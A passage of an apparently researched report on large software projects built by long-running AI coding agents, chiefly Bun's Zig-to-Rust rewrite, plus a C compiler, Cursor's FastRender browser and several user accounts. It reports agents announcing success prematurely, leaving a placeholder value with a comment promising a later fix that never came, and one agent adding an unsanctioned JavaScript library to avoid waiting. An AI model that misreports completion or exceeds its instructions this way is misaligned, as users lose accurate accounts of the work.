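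By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one. All 19 had been fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Here is one of them in simplified form:

- Zig: `assert(insertStale(file) == expected)`
- Rust: `debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)`

Both lines are written to check a number that comes from calling `insertStale` (`insert_stale` in Rust). That call also adds a file to the list that Bun's development server uses to update a page while a programmer is editing it. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always runs whatever is inside the brackets. Rust's `debug_assert!` runs only in debug builds, which developers use for testing. In release builds, which users get, the compiler removes the whole line, including the call to `insert_stale`. As a result,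 release builds never added the file to the list, and live updating broke for some projects that use React, a popular library for building web pages.

A reviewer comparing the two lines would see an assertion translated as an assertion. The Rust code compiles and passes a test on a debug build. To catch the mistake, the reviewer has to know how Zig and Rust differ in handling assertions and notice that the expression inside this one has a side effect.

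Another regression was closer to a false completion. An agent used a temporary value of 64 where the Zig code had 2,048, with a comment that a later phase would supply the right number, but the value was never replaced. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could track from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that. Going over the limit also exposed an old counting error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. The Rust version crashed, whereas the Zig version on macOS and Linux would have written past the end of its memory.

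### How large the job was

Sumner estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. Nobody tested this estimate, and he has reasons to favor the agents, but it isn't absurd. At 250 working days a year, each engineer would have had to translate about 700 lines a day and get them to pass the tests on every platform. Sumner had some basis for the estimate, since Bun began as his own line-by-line translation of another program, done without AI.

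The rewrite can be counted in all five of the ways set out at the start:

| Measure | The Bun rewrite |
|---|---|
| Human-equivalent time | About 6,000 hours, if an engineer works 2,000 hours a year and Sumner's estimate is right |
| Run time | 11 days, or at most 264 hours |
| Longest reported unattended stretch | About 11.5 hours |
| Agent-hours | At most about 16,900, if all 64 agents had worked the whole time |
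| Human hours | Unknown, but 3 hours of preparation plus monitoring for most of 11 days |

Gergely writes that the agents fixed compiler errors from midnight until 11:30 a.m. while Sumner and his team slept. It isn't quite clear from the log of saved changes whether the agents ran unattended the whole time. They saved only 21 changes between 5 and 9 that morning, then 1,153 in the next two hours. A long round of fixes may have been saved at once, or someone may have restarted a stalled run.

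The 6,000 hours are more than a hundred times the work week that METR's latest update gives for the best models. The two figures don't conflict, because METR counts a task as long only if its parts depend on one another, and the agents working alone did a very large number of much smaller jobs. The average file in Bun had about 370 lines, and with the guide and the table written, an agent could translate one file without knowing much about the others. Some of the work, such as untangling the circular dependencies, was harder to divide, but Sumner chose the next step and wrote or revised the workflow for it.

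They also had an unusually complete specification. The Zig program defined the correct behaviour in full detail, and agents could find their errors by running over a million checks. A developer who asks for a new program from a design document has neither. Gergely says that anyone hoping to repeat the rewrite needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens without knowing how well it will work. He also quotes the developer Mitchell Hashimoto, who called $165,000 "an incredible deal" and thought the rewrite confirmed that Fable is best at hard, focused tasks with a clear measure of success.

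Sumner says the team would never have done the rewrite by hand and would have kept fixing the bugs one at a time, so the agents didn't save Bun three engineers' salaries for a year. The rewrite may be worth either more or less than those salaries.

### Andrew Kelley's objections

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, replied the next day in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He is no more neutral than Sumner, because Bun used to donate $60,000 a year to the foundation behind Zig and relations between the two projects had broken down. But he accepts that the rewrite succeeded, and admits he hadn't thought the technology was ready for it.

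Sumner's case for merging a million lines of code that people had mostly not read depends heavily on the test suite. In his most important objection, Kelley asks why that suite should be good enough for the Rust code when it had missed all the bugs in the Zig version that made Sumner want to switch.

Part of the answer is that the suite was used this time to check that the new program behaved like the old one, which it can do fairly well even if both contain bugs it doesn't look for. Rust's compiler was supposed to deal with many of the memory bugs. Sumner also says he read a lot of the code himself, with the Zig and the Rust side by side, but he can't have read most of it before the merge. Reading a million lines in 11 days would have meant reading about 9,000 an hour for ten hours a day. Kelley is right to the extent that Bun relied on the reviewing agents for behaviour that no test covered,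 and the 19 regressions show that they missed things.

Most of his other objections concern whether Rust deserves the credit for Bun's improvements:

- **Bugs.** Kelley says projects get rid of bugs mainly by putting engineering time into finding them, and that Sumner wrongly presents the choice as one between a style guide and a new language.
- **Speed.** Sumner credits a gain of 2 to 5% to link-time optimization, which lets the compiler optimize across the boundary between Rust and C++. Kelley replies that Zig has supported link-time optimization for as long as Bun has existed.
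- **Size.** Bun's program file shrank by 18 MB on both Linux and Windows, but Kelley says the work behind this had nothing to do with the rewrite. By Sumner's own figures, the rewrite accounts for 6.8 MB of the reduction on Linux and 3.8 MB on Windows, and later work for the rest.
- **Compile time.** Kelley's own project of about 600,000 lines of Zig compiles from scratch in 16 seconds. He asks for Bun's figure after the rewrite, which Sumner's report leaves out.

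Sumner and Kelley also contradict each other about whether the Bun team used fuzzing, which feeds a program random input to find crashes. Sumner writes that Bun fuzzed the Zig version around the clock. Kelley says the Bun team told him on calls that they weren't fuzzing anything.

AkitaOnRails, a blogger who supports the rewrite, replied to Kelley. *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends Sumner's process but concedes that the gains in speed and size had several causes. It argues that Zig has its own tools for catching memory errors, but that they work mostly when tests run, whereas Rust reports many errors before the program runs. Bun's team could have made the Zig code stricter, but that would also have been a rewrite, and nobody knows which would have cost less. AkitaOnRails also notes that Sumner had every institutional incentive to turn the project into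 a showcase for Claude. The blogger prepared the reply with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had done much of the rewrite.

These disputes matter more for choosing between Zig and Rust than for judging the agents, which would have translated the same half a million lines whether or not the move was wise.

### The stable release and its bugs

The Rust version went into wide use before Bun officially released it. Sumner reports that Claude Code had been running on it since 17 June and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) checked his own copy of Claude Code in July and found the unreleased Bun 1.4.0 inside, along with the names of 563 Rust source files.

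Prisma, a company that hosts applications, also tested the Rust version. It had found that Bun's pool of database connections stopped working after a paused machine woke up, because Bun still counted dead connections as live. A Prisma engineer whom Sumner quotes says the Rust version handled the same failures perfectly. That is good evidence that the new version works, but weaker evidence that the translation was accurate. A faithful translation would have copied a mistake in how Bun counts connections, so the fix may have come from other changes to the same version.

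The stable release followed on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. The announcement, *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), reports that Bun uses up to 35% less memory and starts faster on Linux. It attributes the lower processor use to changes in how Bun manages memory and schedules cleanup, which aren't simply results of moving to Rust. The size savings had shrunk by then to 11.5 MB on Linux and about 9 MB on Windows for ordinary PCs, and the macOS version had grown slightly.

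The first patch came out 15 days later. *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026) lists fixes for 202 issues, and 15 of the entries describe regressions in 1.4.0. In some serious cases, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less could time out too early, downloads could lose their last part, and programs could exit before a network connection had opened. Neither the test suite nor three months of use in preview versions had caught these regressions.

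It isn't clear how many of the 15 faults came from the translation, because version 1.4 also brought many new features and changes, and the release notes don't give the cause of each fault. One fault affected how JavaScript turns a list that contains itself into text. It is probably in the JavaScript engine, which is written in C++ and wasn't part of the rewrite. Even so, the 19 regressions in Sumner's July report can't be taken as a final count.

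Rust hasn't ended the memory bugs either. The 1.4.1 notes list several leaks and a few cases where Bun could use memory it had already freed. Some of these involved add-ons written in other languages, which Rust's checks don't cover. In July, about 4% of Bun's Rust code was marked "unsafe", which means the programmer has to guarantee some of what the compiler would normally check.

Bun's notes for the next patch, 1.4.2, list two more regressions, both introduced by 1.4.1. One stopped programs that used a popular web framework from loading after Bun had bundled them. These regressions came from ordinary development after the rewrite, and any fast-moving project has some. We can't tell whether the translation made Bun less reliable, because there is no Zig version with the same new features to compare it with. The releases up to 1.4.2 show that the rewritten program was good enough for the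 team to ship and keep building on, though users were still finding faults months after it had passed every test.

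## Other published projects built by long-running agents

Bun's agents had a finished program to copy, but other projects left more of the design to the agents. Five large ones, which their developers described in January and February 2026, are a C compiler, a web browser, a product for use inside OpenAI, part of the Ladybird browser, and a replacement for the web framework Next.js. Newer models are better than the ones these developers used, so the projects are better evidence about how to organise such work than about what the best agents can do now.

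Two of the five accounts come from the company that made the model: Anthropic employees wrote about the compiler, and OpenAI employees wrote about their in-house product. Cursor built its browser with OpenAI's models and sells software for coding with agents, so it also gained from a good result. The developers of Ladybird and the Next.js replacement work for neither Anthropic nor OpenAI.

### A compiler that agents could check against another compiler

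In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes having 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which was new at the time. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. That is about 20 cents a line, compared with about 16 cents for Bun's rewrite.

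Carlini asked for an optimizing compiler that used no outside libraries, behaved like the widely used compiler GCC, supported several types of processor and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. He specified a few design features and left the rest to the agents. The specification could be short because the C standard and GCC already define most of what a C compiler should do.

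The harness was simple too. No agent was in charge. Each agent worked in its own isolated copy of the project and claimed a task by saving a small text file, so that the others would pick something else. When a session ended, a loop started a new one with an empty context window, and the new agent used progress notes in the project to learn the state of the work. In one case, an agent accidentally shut down its own loop.

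Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. He kept their output to a few lines so that it wouldn't fill the agents' context windows. Agents can't tell how much time has passed and would spend hours running tests, so he added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he set up stricter checks to stop agents from saving changes that broke working code.

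Sixteen agents were useful as long as there were hundreds of unrelated failing tests to divide among them. But the Linux kernel was a single task that either worked or didn't, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. The 16 agents got no further than one would have.

Carlini got around this with GCC. In each trial, GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler handled the rest. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it failed, the agent could give some of those files back to GCC and try again to narrow down the fault. Each agent now had a different set of files and could look for a different bug. This method requires a good existing compiler.

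The agents' compiler can build a working Linux for three families of processors, and large programs such as the database PostgreSQL. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But one early step in starting Linux on a PC needs code that fits into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60, so it uses GCC for that step, which Carlini calls cheating. The agents' own tools for turning compiled code into a finished program were still buggy, and he used GCC's for his demonstration. The programs their compiler produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimizations switched off.

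He tried hard to fix several of these problems and mostly failed, because repairs and new features frequently broke something else.

Carlini describes the agents as working without active human intervention, which is true in that nobody answered their questions or corrected their code as they went. But he kept watching for mistakes and adding tests to catch them, much as Sumner kept revising his workflows for Bun, so the agents weren't unattended for the two weeks. Sessions averaged at most 2.7 hours, since 16 agents running around the clock for 14 days would total about 5,400 agent-hours across the 2,000 sessions.

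He also calls the compiler a clean-room implementation, because the agents had no internet access. But the model's training data very probably included the source code of GCC and other compilers, so the project doesn't show that the model could have designed a compiler without examples. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) summarizes a review of the code by Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools and the language Swift. Lattner was generally impressed and concluded that rewriting and translating software are becoming jobs for AI, which makes design and stewardship more important.

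### Two thousand agents and a browser

Cursor's browser, FastRender, began as a side project by Wilson Lin, an engineer at the company. He chose a browser because it is very hard to build but unusually well specified, and because anyone can see whether a page looks right. The project's files included the public standards for HTML, CSS and JavaScript. The agents compared screenshots of the browser's pages with reference images, and the Rust compiler caught many of their errors.

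Most of Lin's work went into getting the agents to cooperate. A single agent using Claude Opus 4.5 lost track of its plan and kept announcing success far too early. He then gave a group of equal agents a shared file for claiming tasks, with a lock so that only one could change it at a time. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and that 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. Without locks, they still avoided the difficult parts and made small, safe changes.

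Lin then tried putting one agent in charge of planning, assigning, reviewing and merging the work. The agent stopped at random, did the workers' jobs itself and declared the project finished too soon. *Towards self-driving codebases* attributes these failures to giving one agent too many roles. In the final design, planning agents write no code. They divide the project into areas, hand an area to another planner if it is too big, and give single tasks to workers. A worker knows nothing about the rest of the project. When it finishes, it sends its planner a report that includes any doubts and departures from the plan.

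This system ran for about a week on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and wrote over a million lines of code. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin said it peaked at about 2,000 agents, with some 300 on each machine. Nobody could steer the agents during a run, only stop it. If that is right, they worked unattended for the whole week, by far the longest such stretch in any of these projects. Lin changed the instructions between runs as he learned what the agents got wrong.

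Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced on X that the browser "kind of works". Goldman (2026) reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that his post drew more than 6 million views. Developers then downloaded the code and tried to compile it.

### Whether the browser compiled, and whose code it was

Two days after Lin's post, a pseudonymous developer, embedding-shapes, tried to build the browser and got 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), the developer reports checking the last 100 commits, or saved changes, and finding none that compiled cleanly. The project's automatic build checks were also failing. Cursor had given no instructions for building the browser and hadn't pointed to any version that worked.

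Wilson Lin replied on the forum Hacker News that the harness sometimes left the code incomplete, as it had when he published his post, and that he had since added a newer version that compiled. Willison built and ran it a few days later, as he reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a post with the same title as Lin's. When Lin demonstrated the browser to him, GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN all loaded and were usable, though slow. JavaScript was off because an agent had disabled it while other agents worked on the JavaScript engine.

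Lin later explained that he had tolerated broken code on purpose. When every commit had to be correct, one typo could hold up the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. He instead let small errors through and found that agents soon repaired them, so the number stayed low and steady. He conceded that a release would need a separate, cleaned-up copy.

The test of 100 commits is weaker than it sounds. Lin gives a peak rate of about 1,000 commits an hour, at which 100 commits would cover six minutes. At a fifth of that rate, they would cover half an hour. So embedding-shapes had good evidence that the published code was broken, but not for the suspicion that it had never compiled.

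However, the complaint about how Cursor presented the project was fair, because a company that announces a browser should publish a version that people can run. The later repair also doesn't show what the agents had achieved by the time of the announcement. One commenter asked Lin to show what he had done after people failed to compile the code. Repairs by a person would undercut the claim that the agents had needed no help.

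Commenters also disputed Truell's claim that the agents had written the browser's engine from scratch. The Hacker News user nindalf found existing libraries for reading HTML, CSS and JavaScript in the project's list of dependencies. Two of them came from Servo, a browser engine that Mozilla started, and nindalf dismissed FastRender as a needlessly complicated version of Servo. Another commenter examined how the project used the libraries and reported that Servo's code handled a few jobs, such as splitting HTML into its basic pieces and matching CSS rules to parts of a page. According to this commenter, the agents had written most of the layout engine themselves but used a library called Taffy for two common kinds of page layout.

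Lin agreed that the agents should have written some of these parts, and began removing the libraries. He hadn't told the agents which libraries they could use. One agent had apparently added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, to avoid waiting for the agents that were writing a new one. In a later run, Lin listed the forbidden libraries in the instructions, and he reports that this solved the problem. Truell's claim of "from scratch" was wrong, and so was the charge that the agents had only combined Servo with other people's code.

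The most serious criticism was about the design. Gregory Terzian, a Servo developer who posts as polyglotfacto, examined the code that decides when to redraw a page and wrote that it "makes zero sense". In the HTML standard, redrawing is an ordinary task, and the browser must run any waiting follow-up jobs after it. The agents had a copy of the standard but misread it, and their notes treated redrawing as separate from ordinary tasks. Terzian thinks people who know the standards should design the architecture and use agents only to implement it.

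Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) supports part of this with measurements. The firm, which sells the analysis tool it used, gave the code 2.1 stars out of 5 for architecture and 1.3 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of the systems it sees. It expects changes to the code to take about four times as long as in a well-built program. Lin writes that the first version's architecture couldn't have grown into a full browser and blames his specification.

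Software Improvement Group also estimates that people would have needed about 110 years of combined work to write this much code. That figure deserves little weight because it depends on the amount of code, so it rises when agents write the same function twice. The number of lines is also uncertain. Lin's post gives over 1 million, Willison about 1.6 million and Truell more than 3 million.

After criticizing Cursor, embedding-shapes spent three days directing a single Codex agent to build another browser. The browser has 20,000 lines of code and uses no Rust libraries, though it relies on the operating system to draw text and images. In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, Willison (2026) found that it displayed HTML and CSS successfully and called it really impressive. FastRender has about 80 times as much code, and although it attempts much more, that probably doesn't account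 for the whole difference.

### Work that people steered

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built a product over five months without writing any code by hand. Codex wrote about a million lines, including the tests and documentation. Engineers directed it throughout, three at first and seven by the end, and merged about 1,500 sets of changes. Hundreds of OpenAI employees have used the product.

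The team first put all its guidance into one large instruction file, but this left less room for the task in the agent's context, and the file quickly went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines directing the agent to separate, more detailed documents, such as designs, plans and records of past decisions. If the engineers settled a question in a chat, someone had to add the answer to these files, because the agent couldn't see the chat.

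The agents could start their own copy of the application, click through it, take screenshots and read its logs. A typical instruction was to make sure the service started in under 800 milliseconds, which an agent could measure itself. Automatic rules controlled which parts of the program could depend on which others, and the error messages included instructions for fixing violations. Other agents did most of the reviewing, and human review was optional.

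Single runs regularly lasted more than six hours, often overnight. Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked the tools and structure they needed. They also copied existing patterns in the code, including bad ones. For a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up what Lopopolo calls "AI slop". The team later wrote its preferences down as rules and had agents regularly look for violations and propose corrections, most of which a person could review in under a minute.

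Lopopolo estimates that the project took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. He doesn't give a basis for this estimate or say what the project cost, and the product is internal, so outsiders can't inspect its code. He also warns that the results may not carry over to teams that haven't made a similar investment. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, sensibly argues that a harness should direct human input to where it matters most and needn't try to eliminate it.

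Ladybird is an independent browser project. Its founder, Andreas Kling, wanted to move parts of it from C++ to Rust and began with the parts of its JavaScript engine that read a program and turn it into simple instructions. Kling (2026) writes in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* that he used Claude Code and Codex but decided himself what to translate, in what order, and what the Rust should look like. He steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts and afterwards had different models look for mistakes.

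The Rust version had to produce byte-for-byte the same output as the C++ version. This is a stricter check than a test suite, because Kling could run both versions on any JavaScript and compare the results. He compared them while browsing the web and on more than 65,000 tests, and found no regressions and no loss of speed. The Rust version was about 25,000 lines long and took two weeks. He would have expected it to take several months by hand.

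The lack of regressions in Kling's translation is only weak evidence that the close supervision helped. Bun had 19 known regressions two months after its merge, but its translation was about 40 times as large. At the same rate of faults per line, Kling's 25,000 lines would be expected to contain about half a regression, so finding none is unsurprising. Kling also published his results soon after finishing, when few other people had used the new code.

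Cloudflare, which hosts websites, wanted sites built with Next.js to run well on its platform. Faulkner's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* announced a replacement called vinext, which one engineer and an AI model had made for about $1,100 in tokens. In early tests, vinext built websites up to four times as fast as Next.js, and some customers were already using it. daily.dev's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* reports that vinext covers 94% of the functions Next.js offers, with more than 2,000 tests.

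In Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard*, Cloudflare's technology chief says the work was done with no human hands on the keyboard, which can only mean that nobody typed the code. *Cloudflare Vinext*, a blog post, reports more than 800 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6, or over 100 a day at less than $1.40 each. The typical session was therefore probably short, with the engineer choosing the next step. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* points out that Cloudflare's announcement mentions only halfway through that vinext is experimental and that people use it at their own risk. The missing 6% may also matter a great deal to a website that depends on it.

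### The five projects side by side

| | C compiler | FastRender browser | OpenAI's product | Ladybird port | vinext |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author works for the model's maker | Yes, Anthropic | No, but Cursor sells agent software | Yes, OpenAI | No | No |
| Specification | Short brief; GCC as the example | Web standards; Lin's instructions | Documents that grew with the product | The C++ version | The functions of Next.js |
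| Automatic checks | Test suites; comparison with GCC | Rust compiler; screenshots | Tests; rules on structure; trials of the running app | Exact comparison with C++; over 65,000 tests | Over 2,000 tests |
| Agents | 16 | About 2,000 at peak | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; over 800 sessions |
| Time | 2 weeks | About 1 week for the main run | 5 months | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| Token cost | Just under $20,000 | Unknown; perhaps several million dollars | Unknown | Unknown | About $1,100 |
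| Human part | Designed the tests and harness | Wrote instructions, then left the agents alone | 3 to 7 engineers set tasks and rules | Hundreds of small prompts | One engineer directed the model |
| Lines of code | 100,000 | 1 to 3 million, depending on the count | About 1 million | 25,000 | Unknown |
| What worked | Builds Linux for three processor families | Displays some real websites | Has hundreds of internal users | Output identical to the original | Some customers use it |
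| What fell short | Relies on GCC for some steps; inefficient output | JavaScript off; poor architecture | Needed regular clean-up | Reads like C++ | Experimental; 94% coverage |

Software Improvement Group cites an estimate that FastRender cost several million dollars, based on 10 to 20 trillion tokens at list prices. Lin mentions only "trillions of tokens". None of the costs include the time of the people involved.

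### What the better results had in common

The compiler and the Ladybird port have the strongest evidence of success. Both projects had an existing program that gave the right answer for almost any input, so their developers could run the old and new programs on the same input and look for differences, without having to foresee every possible fault. Bun's agents relied mainly on a test suite, and some regressions got through.

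A detailed specification isn't enough. FastRender's agents had thousands of pages of standards, plus existing browsers as examples, and still produced an architecture that experts rejected. Their checks were good at catching code that didn't compile and pages that looked wrong. But a page can look right in a screenshot even if the browser does its work in the wrong order, and the mistake may only show up on a complicated website that depends on that order.

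Cursor's own smaller jobs fit the same pattern. Lin reports that an agent made the video rendering in one of the company's products 25 times faster, and Cursor merged the code. The agent had an existing version to compare with and a number to improve. In another job, agents spent over three weeks moving Cursor's editor from one web framework to another, adding 266,000 lines of code and removing 193,000. The new code was passing the automated tests, but people still had to review it carefully before anyone could use it.

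OpenAI's product had neither a complete specification nor an earlier version to copy, so its engineers decided what to build next, turned users' complaints into requirements, and added rules whenever the agents went wrong. The work took five months. A project can therefore do without a full specification, but people then have to keep making the missing decisions.

The speed of the checks also matters, because an agent that gets results in seconds can try many corrections in an hour. When hundreds of agents compiled the same large program at once, Cursor's machines spent much of their time reading and writing files. In a later run, the agents got several times as much done after the browser was split into smaller parts that could compile separately.

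### Where the work stalled

Adding agents stopped helping when the work couldn't be split into separate parts. Carlini's agents all hit the same kernel bug, and Lin's waited for the same file. Carlini changed the test so that each agent had a separate problem, while Lin assigned some agents to divide up the work. Neither solution would help much when each step depends on the one before, as in the tasks METR counts as long.

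Another problem was that the agents followed instructions very literally. Lin told his to implement the web standards, and some spent their time on features that hardly any website uses. He assumed they would keep the browser reasonably fast, but they didn't until he asked for speed and set time limits. Nobody could redirect the agents during a run, so hundreds of them could act on such a misunderstanding for days.

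The projects also ran into trouble as their programs grew. Once the compiler reached a certain size, almost every improvement broke something, and OpenAI's agents spread bad patterns through the code until people intervened. Tests can stop an agent from breaking a feature, but they don't show it how to organize a program so that the next feature is easy to add. Lopopolo writes that his team, whose project began in August 2025, doesn't yet know how the architecture of a program written entirely by agents will hold up over several years.

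Some of these limits have moved quickly. Carlini had given the same compiler task to earlier Claude models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux, and Carlini hadn't expected anything close to that so early in 2026.

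## Individual users' reports of delegating from a design document

Most people who delegate long jobs to agents have a subscription, one project and perhaps a spare evening, not a team of engineers or $165,000 to spend on tokens. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor with early access to Claude Fable 5, described one such job in *what it feels like to work with mythos* (One Useful Thing, June 2026). His research involves sorting people's written answers into categories, such as how innovative an idea is, and he wanted software that would help AI models do the sorting reliably. Fable wrote a 19-page design document and then worked from it for nine and a half hours.

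The resulting program, Concord, calibrates AI ratings against human ones and analyses the results. Mollick spent an hour with it and found some errors and omissions, partly caused by the design he had asked for. Fable then corrected them. He expects a software engineer would find more bugs. An hour is enough to see whether the program does roughly what he wanted, but probably not to tell whether its statistics are right in every case, which researchers would need to know before relying on it.

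Users choose whether to publish these reports, so the reports are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. Several describe the method in enough detail for others to copy it, and the methods have a lot in common. The model usually writes most of the design document, while the user answers questions and corrects drafts.

### The interview before the document

In *How I Code Today (Mar 2026)* (2026), a developer reports starting a project by giving Claude a rough idea and telling it to ask questions. For Mahilo, a system that lets one person's AI agent message another's through a central registry, Claude asked whether the registry should be able to read the messages and what should happen if the recipient couldn't be reached. The developer answered that the registry could read them for now, with full encryption to follow, and that users should be able to set rules such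 as never passing on medical information.

Those two wishes conflict because a registry can't enforce rules about the content of messages it can't read. Claude pointed this out and offered to design the rules so they could also run on the user's own machine. Otherwise, the developer would have discovered the problem halfway through building the system, when it would have been hard to fix.

*AI Log 3*, from May 2026, describes a stricter version called grilling, adapted from a short instruction by the developer Matt Pocock. The user and the agent first explore two or three directions. Once the user picks one, the agent asks about every decision that direction implies, one question at a time. The agent must look for the answer in the code before asking, recommend an answer to each question, and state its assumptions. If the user replies "whatever you think", it must ask again.

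Grilling directly addresses the gaps in instructions that otherwise leave an agent guessing. But users can easily accept a recommended answer without thinking about it. In the session shown in *AI Log 3*, the user confirmed 15 decisions and deferred none, so we can't tell how many they would have made differently without a suggestion.

### A design document in outline

Mahilo had three documents, each more detailed than the last. Their structure was roughly this:

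- **Design document**, over 1,000 lines, without code and readable by a non-programmer
  - Executive summary, vision and goals
  - What the system covers and what it leaves out
  - Overview of the architecture
  - Core concepts, including how messages travel and how the privacy rules work
- **Technical document**
  - Classes and the flow of data between them
  - Formats for requests and replies
  - Database tables
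- **Task list**, with at least 51 tasks in five phases
  - For each task: an identifier, status, priority, the tasks it depends on, acceptance criteria and notes

One task was to build the part of the registry that accepts messages, which depended on an earlier task to record which users were friends. To count as done, the code had to check that the sender and recipient were friends, recognize repeated requests so it didn't send a message twice, and reject messages over a maximum size. An agent can test each of these requirements much more easily than an instruction such as "handle messages properly".

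The developer spent the most time reviewing the design document, because they had once built for two days before noticing that the project was solving the wrong problem. Subagents studied the existing code before the technical document was written, because Claude had previously rewritten existing functions. Mahilo ended up with about 6,800 lines of documentation and 6,200 lines of code.

Phillip Gales, a founder who built a research tool for hedge funds with Claude and Codex, used a similar structure. *Anatomy of an AI-Built Product* (Gales, 2026) describes implementation plans that each list the decisions already made, the files to change, the tests, and how to undo the release if it fails. He thinks the most useful section is the list of things that should not change. His account also promotes his company's products and doesn't give the model versions.

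### Building with one model and reviewing with another

Mahilo's developer made each task small enough for one session and had the agents keep a progress file, so the developer could start a new session just by telling the agent to continue.

Claude wrote Mahilo's technical document and Codex reviewed it. The design used a digital signature to prove that a message hadn't changed in transit. Codex noticed that the sender and the receiver would each convert the message to text before calculating the signature, and might put the fields in a different order, so a genuine message could fail the check. The developer thinks the tests might have missed this, because they would have run the sender and the receiver on the same software.

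In *AI Log 3*, a more expensive model writes instructions for a cheaper one, which carries them out in a separate copy of the project without seeing the earlier conversation. The expensive model then goes through a 14-point checklist, which includes running the tests and looking for changes outside the agreed scope. Another agent reviews the combined work before the user accepts it.

One job done this way was building a tool to repair broken links between documents. During the grilling, the user had decided that the tool should change a link's destination but not its visible label. The agent's code also changed the label when it had the same text as the destination. The reviewing agent found this in its second round, in time to fix it before the merge. The job changed 31 files and took four delegations and three rounds of review.

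### Leaving the agent alone

Some users try to prevent interruptions altogether. In August, Willison had Fable 5 build a 3D game from a brief he wrote on his phone. The brief told it to "Work independently" and not to ask him for further design decisions. This is reasonable for a game, where a surprising choice does little harm. In a job with real users' data, the same instruction would stop the agent from asking the questions that grilling is meant to raise.

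Pixelhop's *Our first real test of Fable 5* describes rebuilding much of an application and moving it to a new database. The agent divided the work into nine milestones and submitted each separately for review. It worked for about four hours, during which the user spent 15 minutes answering questions and changing two internet address settings. The agent stopped for decisions, although the account describes the whole job as done in one shot.

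The Platform Layer's *I tested Fable 5 on a real engineering project*, also about the June release, describes a test on a project that started with about 33,000 lines of code, 14,000 lines of documentation and 17 design images. The user turned off permission requests, kept the laptop awake, and asked Fable to look for gaps in the project before writing code. Fable finished after about two hours, but none of the application's ten screens was presentable.

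The user then told the model to make all ten screens presentable and "do whatever it takes", and went to bed. After three more hours, the model had made real progress, but the interface was still not what the user had hoped for. The user concluded that tight constraints had made the model too careful. That may be right, but the second run also built on the first run's work and had a much clearer goal, so the looser instruction may not have caused the improvement.

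### A long session and two disappointments

*36 Hours with Fable* (June 2026) is a developer's full record of an attempt to finish lightweaver, a program for creating moving patterns by connecting boxes on a screen. The patterns are for an art installation with more than 14,000 lights. The developer had worked on the program on and off since 2024, and gave Fable one long prompt to complete it.

Fable had subagents survey the existing code and found that no data could pass from one box to the next. The developer had forgotten to mention this, and Fable added the missing part to its plan. It also kept the core of the program separate from the game engine that displays it, so agents could test the core with ordinary tools. After several hours, most of the features worked. The remaining bugs were mainly in the interface, which agents couldn't easily test.

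The developer spent much of the remaining time reporting faults and asking for changes. The 36 hours include a night's sleep, so they don't measure how long the agent ran or how long it worked unattended. The program still wasn't ready for release when the account was published.

Stefan Imhoff's *A Design Engineer's Guide to Agentic Coding* describes a worse experience in early 2026. He gave Claude Code a long brief for rebuilding his website, along with finished page designs and a full set of style rules. It wrote a ten-phase plan of nearly 600 lines and completed the first few phases in under an hour. The pages looked almost identical to designs that had taken him two weeks, and he sent screenshots to his friends.

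When Imhoff read the code, he found a lot of duplication, disorganized layouts, and parts of the old website mixed up with the new one. He considered giving up. After two weeks he spent a full day listing the faults on every page, and agents worked through them over the following weeks. The whole project took six weeks and more than 110 tickets. Imhoff mostly blames himself, for giving poor instructions and for using Claude Sonnet, a cheaper model, for most tasks. His documents described the site's appearance in great detail but apparently had much less about how to organize the code, which the agent did badly.

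In *Astra for Coding* (Ronacher, 7 September 2026), Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, describes letting OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra run unattended for 35 hours to build a version of the Python language with two major changes. He left the planning and the use of subagents entirely to the model. It added a net 75,000 lines of code and hadn't stopped when he switched it off. He found "absolutely nothing of value" in the result, and the use of a cheap model can't explain that. The cost is unclear, because he gives about 4 billion tokens in one place and about 1 billion, worth some $1,200, in another.

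Ronacher calls his own prompting stupid, and he didn't give the model a design document to follow. The run is therefore weak evidence against careful delegation. But he reports similar bad code from Astra in his ordinary work, and says earlier models given this kind of experiment usually stopped sooner and left something he could understand.

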